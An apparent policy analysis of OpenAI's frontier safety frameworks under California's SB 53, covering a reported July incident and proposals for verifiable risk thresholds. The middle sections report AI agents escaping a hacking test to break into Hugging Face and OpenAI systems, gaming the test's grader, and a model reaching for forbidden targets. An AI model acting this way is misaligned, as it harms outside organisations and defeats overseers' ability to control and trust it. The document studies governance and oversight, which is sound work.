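The Preparedness Framework was probably OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. The law had required a published framework since 1 January, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now designates for that purpose, dates only from 28 May. The Midas Project and Nolan both treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In the reply that Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the text, not whether the law made it enforceable. An investigator could settle the matter by asking OpenAI which document it had designated at the time.

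OpenAI's new framework has no clause that requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches cyber Tier 2. Anyone making the Midas Project's complaint about a model released after 28 May would have to point to the requirement in the voluntary document and argue that OpenAI's cross-references make it binding.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. California didn't use SB 53's penalty provision in its November lawsuit, so no court has had to decide how to read the framework.

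The complaint was strongest as a claim that OpenAI had broken a rule. OpenAI had treated the model as High and had nearly admitted that its monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need, but it was unclear whether the requirement applied. If the requirement is unconditional, a court could settle that from the text alone. If it depends on autonomy, the court would need the proxy scores, any cut-offs OpenAI used, and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons, none of which is public.

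The complaint established much less about the model's abilities, since the evidence on autonomy was mixed. It was also weak as a misstatement claim. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and it had published its reading of the framework on the day of release, which would help it claim good faith. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, but there is no evidence of whether staff noticed this during an ordinary review of the text or only after someone pointed out that the safeguards weren't ready. The difference would matter a good deal.

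### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical threshold

In July, AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. No human directed them to do this. They were running on an unreleased research model and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dispute this time was about the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported the views of three critics. Calvin said it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. On whether the model met them, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading "would say yes". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network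 said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level and said it would publish a technical report.

A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The table compares each element of the definition with what OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July and what it added in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

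| Element | Public facts | Room for denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exploits route:** develops working zero-day exploits | OpenAI confirms that agents found and used zero-days in software it ran in-house and in Hugging Face's platform | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | Agents gained full control of one Hugging Face server and administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | The definition has no severity scale, and the most serious kinds of flaw may be missing |
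| in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI's research infrastructure, and an application on a third company's cloud platform | Three may not be "many", and OpenAI could say that the systems were not hardened or not critical |
| without human intervention | OpenAI writes that "no human directed" the actions | Very little |
| **Strategy route:** devises and carries out novel attacks from start to finish | OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote of "novel attack paths" | Agents also relied on login credentials that other people had left exposed |
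| against "hardened targets" | OpenAI had called its test environment "highly isolated" | It later added many controls that had been missing |
| given only a high-level goal | The task was a set of hacking exercises, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | OpenAI hasn't published the prompt |

Johnston himself raised the doubt about "all severity levels". He thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw than the agents had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. This is a fair reading, and under it OpenAI could accept every fact about the breach and still deny that the exploits route was met.

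The strategy route has no such phrase, so a denial there would depend mainly on the word "hardened". The High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened targets" and Critical mentions "hardened" ones, so only the word "reasonably" separates the two descriptions. Hugging Face runs a large commercial platform, and its security team detected and stopped the intrusion. But the agents gained some of their access through exposed credentials, a common weakness. OpenAI's own environment is just as hard to classify. To deny that it was hardened, the company would have to say that it had tested the hacking ability of its most capable models in a weakly defended environment.

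The term "critical systems" leaves OpenAI less room for interpretation than it may seem to. The framework lists hacking "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure" among the harms a Critical model could do, and agents did get into OpenAI infrastructure. The passage doesn't define "critical systems", but it shows what kind of target OpenAI had in mind.

OpenAI could also object that the threshold covers what "a model" can do, while hundreds of agents carried out the breach. It wrote in August that sharing discoveries had amplified the agents' abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". The framework weakens this objection because it instructs evaluators to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, and an attacker could also run hundreds of copies.

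The breach is better evidence of the agents' ability than the test they were taking. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so a score would have shown a model failing more than a fifth of them. Scores from these runs could also overstate ability, because most of the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's grader didn't check how they got them.

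### What the required framework covered

By July, the Frontier Governance Framework was in force. Its cyber Tier 3 matches Critical in wording but not in scope or consequences.

The voluntary framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier. The required one covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI doesn't list those cases. The breach looks like an example of that risk, so the research model may have been covered, but outsiders can't tell from the text. GPT-5.6 Sol was covered from its release if it met the law's compute threshold.

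OpenAI doesn't promise in the required framework to halt development at any tier. If the remaining risk is too high, it won't deploy the model without further mitigation. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". A reader could infer that development should stop when the risk is unacceptable, but the framework doesn't say so. The halt that Calvin and the others asked about was therefore a voluntary promise, and breaking it would not by itself violate SB 53.

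There may be a better claim under SB 53 that involves no threshold. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the duty to comply covers any practice a framework describes. OpenAI wrote in its required framework that its environments are "continuously monitored" and that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections. It admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its monitoring of model behaviour had not covered all training and test runs in which models used tools. OpenAI could answer that the framework passage is about protecting its models from theft, and that the sandboxes existed even though they failed. Still, an investigator could check these promises against company logs without having to decide what "hardened" means.

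The February dispute also returned. GPT-5.6 Sol was a High model, and Johnston argued that the agents' days of independent work showed the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said was missing from GPT-5.3-Codex. If so, OpenAI's own reading of its voluntary framework would have required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could still say that a test run isn't a deployment. It had left its deployment safeguards off during the evaluation to measure the models' full ability. That is a normal reason to remove refusals, but the voluntary framework's requirement is meant to protect against the model itself, and that protection matters during a test of hacking ability.

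### From the breach to Astra's designation

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a different model, Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, but it didn't stop all development.

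OpenAI described broader changes on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still delaying its largest planned training run. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and all tests involving tools, on models "of Sol capability or higher". If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike OpenAI's capability thresholds, this rule has a number and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But OpenAI announced it in a blog post, not in its framework, and only OpenAI can see whether staff follow it.

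The same post promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it apparently didn't. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, using the existing definition and mentioning no new version. By then, it also hadn't published the clearer wording on long-range autonomy that it promised in February.

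OpenAI relied on several kinds of evidence for Astra's designation:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen that test's material in training, so it built a new version with 20 recent high-severity flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

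OpenAI gave no score at which a model becomes Critical, but its reasoning helps outsiders interpret the definition. The hardened targets it named were one browser and one operating system. It paraphrased the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" and did not mention severity levels. If two such products were enough for "many", it is harder to argue that the July agents fell short because they broke into only a few systems. OpenAI could still distinguish the cases by how well protected the targets were, since browsers and operating systems have had years of attention from skilled attackers and a package service or data platform may have had less.

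The designation also shows that the Critical threshold measures ability, not behaviour. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with tempting targets nearby, and ran it without cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI gave its highest rating to Astra, which stayed within its limits, while one of the models that had broken out remained at High. This is consistent, because a well-behaved model can still be dangerous if someone misuses it.

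It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. A charitable account is that it spent the 25 days between the two announcements working out what safeguards a Critical model needed, restricted work on Astra in the meantime, and made the designation once it had both the evidence and the safeguards. A sceptic would say that a company which designates a model only when the safeguards are ready will never have to halt. OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. An outsider would need to know when the Safety Advisory Group concluded that Astra was Critical, and what standard it used for the safeguards, to choose between these accounts.

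### Whether OpenAI classified the July models

OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Sol but does not appear to have published a level for the research model that drove the breach. In the 7 August post, it wrote that "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" had been assessed as High and not Critical. The wording doesn't show whether "previous models" included the research model, or whether OpenAI had assessed Sol again after the breach. When OpenAI designated Astra, it called it "the first model we are designating at this level", which implies that it had not designated the research model as Critical. OpenAI may have assessed the research model and found it below the Critical threshold, or it may never have reached a decision.

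OpenAI had said on 28 July that it would go over the matter with the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework once its review was complete. It published its technical report on 26 August, along with an independent one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI calls the research model "highly capable" and "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Scale is not a capability level, and in July OpenAI had described the same model as "even more capable" than Sol. The technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls the abilities on display "a critical shift in the security landscape", using "critical" in its ordinary sense and not as a classification.

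The independent researchers had far better access than most outsiders. According to Forlini, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and they corrected OpenAI's first public account, which was that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their report is mainly about how the agents collaborated and why. They did not investigate the question about Critical, though their access could have helped to answer it.

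The limited dates also matter because evidence from May and June could show whether OpenAI had reason to reassess the research model before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI says an internal team saw some of these signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand their significance.

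OpenAI had already treated the research model in some ways as if it were Critical. It deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access, which is arguably stricter than halting its development. If OpenAI had later declared the model Critical, it would have been admitting that it had trained and tested a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires during development. That gave the company a reason not to settle whether the model was Critical, though nothing public shows that this was its motive.

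The breach showed that OpenAI's models could find unknown flaws and attack real companies without human direction, which OpenAI doesn't dispute. It didn't prove that the models had met the Critical definition, because OpenAI alone interprets the terms "hardened", "many" and "all severity levels". The critics had a strong case about the models' capabilities and a plausible case that OpenAI had broken a voluntary rule. They had little basis for claiming that OpenAI had made a misstatement, since it seems never to have said publicly that the research model was below Critical.

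OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after three test results because it couldn't rule that level out, and it announced a similar doubt about Astra within a day of reaching it. Given this precautionary practice, it seems more useful to ask what evidence ruled out Critical for the research model, which had just broken into another company, than to ask whether the model was Critical. If the Safety Advisory Group considered this, there should be a record, because the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. State investigators could demand that record. Employees may also ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, so they could find out whether the group made a recommendation for this model.

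## How a threshold could be written so that others can check it

OpenAI could leave the July question open because only OpenAI could say what its definition of Critical meant. Developers agree in principle that thresholds shouldn't work like this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and the text they agreed to includes the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes that commitment and argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

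There are at least five ways to write a threshold that outsiders could check more easily, and a developer can use several at once.

### A published test that triggers a review

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, pairs a descriptive threshold with a measurable test. Its lower cyber tier covers models that could carry out damaging attacks by themselves at no more than the cost of human experts. A model counts as having this ability if it can solve, "with 50% reliability", hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The November version adds a higher tier for multi-day campaigns, which uses 40-hour challenges.

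Because METR measures difficulty in hours of expert work, a developer can replace challenges that are no longer useful without changing the threshold. The wording still needs to specify whether 50% is an average across challenges or the reliability required on each one. A model that always solves half of the challenges and never solves the others has the same 50% average as a model that solves each challenge on half of its attempts.

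For chemical and biological weapons, METR would presume that a model has reached the tier if its proxy test scores are similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of all three took precautions because their models might have reached a similar tier. The presumption would hold unless later evidence, such as a laboratory uplift trial, indicated otherwise, so the company would have to provide that evidence. The weakness is that the comparison relies on declarations that developers made as a precaution.

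*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two triggers: a test of what a model can do, and a set of safety benchmarks that probe directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. To limit cost, evaluators would run the safety benchmarks only on models that reach a set level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The proposal concerns which models the EU should classify as having systemic risk, and it isn't the Commission's position, but a developer could use the same structure for its own tiers. With both results, a reader could tell a model that can't help an attacker from one that can but usually refuses.

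The objections to a published score matter much less if the score only obliges the company to start a review and act cautiously until the review ends. The usual objection is false precision, since a model at 49% is hardly safer than one at 51%. Published tests also become less informative over time or end up in training data, and Vanschoren concedes that many safety benchmarks cover narrow questions and that expert adversaries may get around a fixed one. These are good reasons not to let a score decide the matter. If it only starts a review, a badly chosen value would give the company some unnecessary work or deprive the public of one prompt for review, which other evidence could still supply.

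### A score that only a regulator or auditor sees

A developer could give its test and cut-off to a regulator or auditor and publish only the description. This would keep the test away from model trainers and attackers. California already receives developers' assessments of the risk from models used in-house in this way, as DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains.

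California may soon have more bodies that could hold such scores. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. His administration's November recommendations would add licensed verifiers who turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

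When a cut-off is secret, nobody outside the company and the regulator will notice if the regulator is short of staff or agrees too readily with the company. But the developer can still publish when it set the cut-off, whether the cut-off has changed since then, and whether the new model exceeded it.

The developer could also prove later that it hadn't moved the cut-off after seeing the results. Before testing, it would put the test, the cut-off and a long random string in a file, run the file through a hash function, and publish the short code that comes out. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, but changing one character of the file would produce a different code. When an investigator or court opens the file, anyone given a copy can recompute the code and compare it with the published one. Without the random string, an outsider who knew the rest of the file could find the cut-off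 by trying every score from 0 to 100 until the codes matched. The published code would prove only that the developer had kept the cut-off it chose, not that the cut-off was sensible.

### A limit on the risk itself

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In its template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation and the British nuclear industry both use numeric limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

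A simple risk model shows the difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will accept at most a 1% rise in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. It estimates that 50 groups a year will try to use its model for one, that 10% of them will get past the safeguards, and that the model adds 0.1 percentage points to each of those groups' chance of success. The rise in risk is roughly

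50 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.5%

This is within the limit. But if each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.02% to about 13%. A company that wanted to release the model could easily choose defensible estimates that keep the result within the limit. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive to produce low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds, along with the difficulty of estimating risks from AI at all.

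They reply that the limit should mainly help set capability thresholds, which decisions should be based on for now. In the example, about five groups a year get past the safeguards, so the 1% limit allows the model to add at most 0.2 percentage points to each group's chance. The company would set its capability threshold at the test score where experts think the model adds that much. If better safeguards let only 2% of groups through, the model could add a full percentage point before reaching the limit.

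An outsider who saw this calculation could dispute the number of groups or the strength of the safeguards separately, which isn't possible when a threshold just says "severe". They could also tell whether a company had raised its threshold because its safeguards had improved or because it had decided to accept more risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, since the choice means weighing harms against benefits for the whole society.

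Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale of SB 53's figures. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. As described there, the draft, like SB 53, sets no minimum probability, so the two sides would probably argue in court about what counts as "foreseeable".

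### A threshold tied to events

A developer could also promise to treat a model as over the threshold once a specified event happens, such as the model breaking into someone else's defended system. Outsiders may have better evidence of this than of any test score, because the victim has its own logs and doesn't need the developer's cooperation. The event would also show that the model has the capability, so nobody would have to argue about whether testing had fully elicited it.

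*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June proposal for legislation, uses events to define the incidents that developers would have to report within 15 days. These include theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's November recommendations would cut the state's own 15-day limit to 48 hours. A reporting duty doesn't reclassify the model, but a framework could easily add that consequence.

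An event trigger is a poor main threshold for weapons because it takes effect too late. A biological threshold of this kind would apply only after the first attack, and the absence of an attack shows very little about a model's ability. Event triggers work better for cyber offence, where models cause many small incidents before a large one, and where a break-in that harms nobody can still show that the ability exists. Even there, they should supplement testing.

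### A published rule for deciding and disagreeing

The easiest improvement is to write down who decides, by what date, and what happens to a dissenting view. Anthropic's proposal would require a framework to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. METR's August template requires a governance board and an outside organisation to approve a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) before a company uses a model in-house that has reached the AI research tier. The template also requires the company to announce that a model has reached the sabotage tier, even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

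Anthropic also describes a review by an independent evaluator, which would see the unredacted risk report, question the company, and test its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish whether it disagreed with the report's main claims, especially the overall level of risk. Under one enforcement option, a government agency could seek remedies if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that safeguards didn't remove, but it couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk. The choice of evaluator would matter a great deal because the agency would depend so heavily on the evaluator's finding.

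Companies could shop for lenient evaluators, and Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. Even good evaluators have a commercial reason to avoid offending the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters. California's advisers suggest having state officials assign evaluations.

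A company can follow a procedure perfectly and still reach the wrong answer. A decision rule can't fix bad judgement, but it can make the judgement visible to someone who disagrees with it. Unlike a benchmark, it also doesn't go out of date when models improve. Staff may stop writing down doubts if they expect a prosecutor to read them. Having an outside evaluator write the dissent partly solves this, because the evaluator isn't putting its own employer at risk.

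### A cyber threshold rewritten

A typical threshold might be written like this: "A model reaches our upper cyber tier if it gives small groups substantial help in attacking well-defended organisations. Our safety board decides on the totality of the evidence." The table applies the six questions to this invented example and to a replacement.

| Question | Original | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
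| What ability? | Helping small groups attack well-defended organisations | Taking control of a network with ordinary commercial defences, with no human help after the first instruction |
| Which test? | None | 100 simulated networks, of which a random half are public and an independent testing body keeps the rest |
| What value? | "Substantial" | Success on at least 50% of all attempts across the 100 networks, or one confirmed real case of the model taking control of another organisation's system, by any means, with no person directing the attack |
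| What baseline? | None | Professional testers without AI; on each network, half of the panel succeeded within eight hours |
| What conditions? | None | The most capable version, with refusals removed, the same tools as the panel, and ten attempts at each network |
| Who decides, by what rule? | The board, on all the evidence | Either trigger puts the safeguards in place within five days. The board may remove them only after publishing its reasons beside the testing body's written opinion. It may also declare the tier reached on any other evidence |

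The value of 50% follows from the baseline. On every network, half of the professionals succeeded within a working day, so a model that succeeds half the time matches their success rate.

A university could now run the public half of the test on the released model. Suppose it gets 320 successes in 500 attempts, or 64%. The full test has 1,000 attempts, so the model can be under the threshold only if it succeeded in fewer than 180 of the 500 attempts on the private networks, or less than 36%. If the networks were split at random, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred, even if the model always succeeded on some networks and always failed on others. The likely explanations are that the model is over the threshold or that it has learned the public networks. The testing body could find out which by testing the released model on the private networks.

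The event trigger would have simplified the July dispute. OpenAI's own account of the breach would have been enough to place the models in the tier, regardless of how the agents got in or whether Hugging Face was "hardened".

The replacement also no longer covers help to human hackers, as the original did. A model that made a mediocre hacker far more dangerous but couldn't finish an attack alone might score 20% on the new test. METR's template has the same gap, and METR suggests that developers consider tiers for this kind of help as well as for full automation. The board could still declare the tier reached on evidence of such help, but nobody could make it do so. Simulated networks also lack the staff who would notice an intruder. A newspaper might report a score of 48% as proof of safety.

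The test would also cost up to $1.2 million, assuming $150 an hour for a panel of ten professionals who each spend up to eight hours on each of the 100 networks. That is about 0.24% of the revenue at which SB 53 starts to require a framework. Several developers could share the panel's results.

The developer could still object that the university gave the model better tools than the panel had, that the professionals were weak, that the simulations were too easy, or that a person had steered the real attack. Other experts could examine each of these claims, but not a claim that the help wasn't "substantial". The safeguards would stay on during the argument, so the company would gain nothing by prolonging it. It could still rewrite the threshold, but readers would see how much it had changed.

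### What existing law allows

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code stands in the way of any of these designs, and each already requires parts of some.

| Design | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published test and score | Allowed, not required | Allowed. "Measurable" tiers arguably need a test and a rule, but the public summary may omit them |
| Score held by a regulator or auditor | Allowed. Developers may redact a published framework on certain grounds and must keep the full text for five years, but needn't file cut-offs with the state | Signatories must give the AI Office the unredacted framework, including any cut-offs in it |
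| Limit on estimated risk | Allowed. The statute fixes the size of a catastrophe but not its probability | Allowed. Tiers may include risk estimates in addition to capabilities |
| Event trigger | Allowed. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents | Allowed in addition to capabilities. Providers must separately report serious incidents |
| Decision rule | Developers must describe how they review assessments when deciding on deployment, but needn't record disagreement | Signatories must describe and justify how they use tiers to accept or reject a risk, but Measure 4.1 doesn't require a record of disagreement |

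### How much detail regulators should demand

The law allows precise thresholds, but most companies still don't write them, which leaves the question of whether regulators should require them. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. That is an argument for detail, because a framework full of undefined adjectives produces very little evidence.

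Anthropic's proposal would require developers to describe their evaluations, the standards they rely on and their safeguards in the framework, but not to state a cut-off. It is stricter about the risk report, which should let a reader follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. That is a good standard, but it applies after the company has its results. A company that hasn't committed to a value beforehand can write a clear and persuasive report around whatever score it got.

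California's advisers recommend that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Common standards would let outsiders compare companies, which is nearly impossible now. However, a benchmark written into a statute in 2025 would probably be out of date by 2026. The plan to have licensed verifiers design the test procedures reduces that risk, because they can replace a test without a new law. Anthropic similarly wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

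For now, it seems best for regulators to require every framework to answer the six questions for each threshold, but to leave the answers to the developer. Where no good test exists, as for manipulation (METR left that tier blank in its August template), the developer would have to say so, explain why, and give a date for trying again. Companies could meet these requirements with the science they already have.

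The strongest reason to require developers to state a value is that, under SB 53, a company that does so voluntarily takes on a legal risk that vaguer competitors avoid. If every large developer had to state one, that disadvantage would mostly disappear. Companies might then set values so high that no model would reach them soon, so regulators would need the power to question values as well as require them. But an absurdly high number is easier to criticise than a vague description, and a company would have to defend it in public before it had a model to sell.
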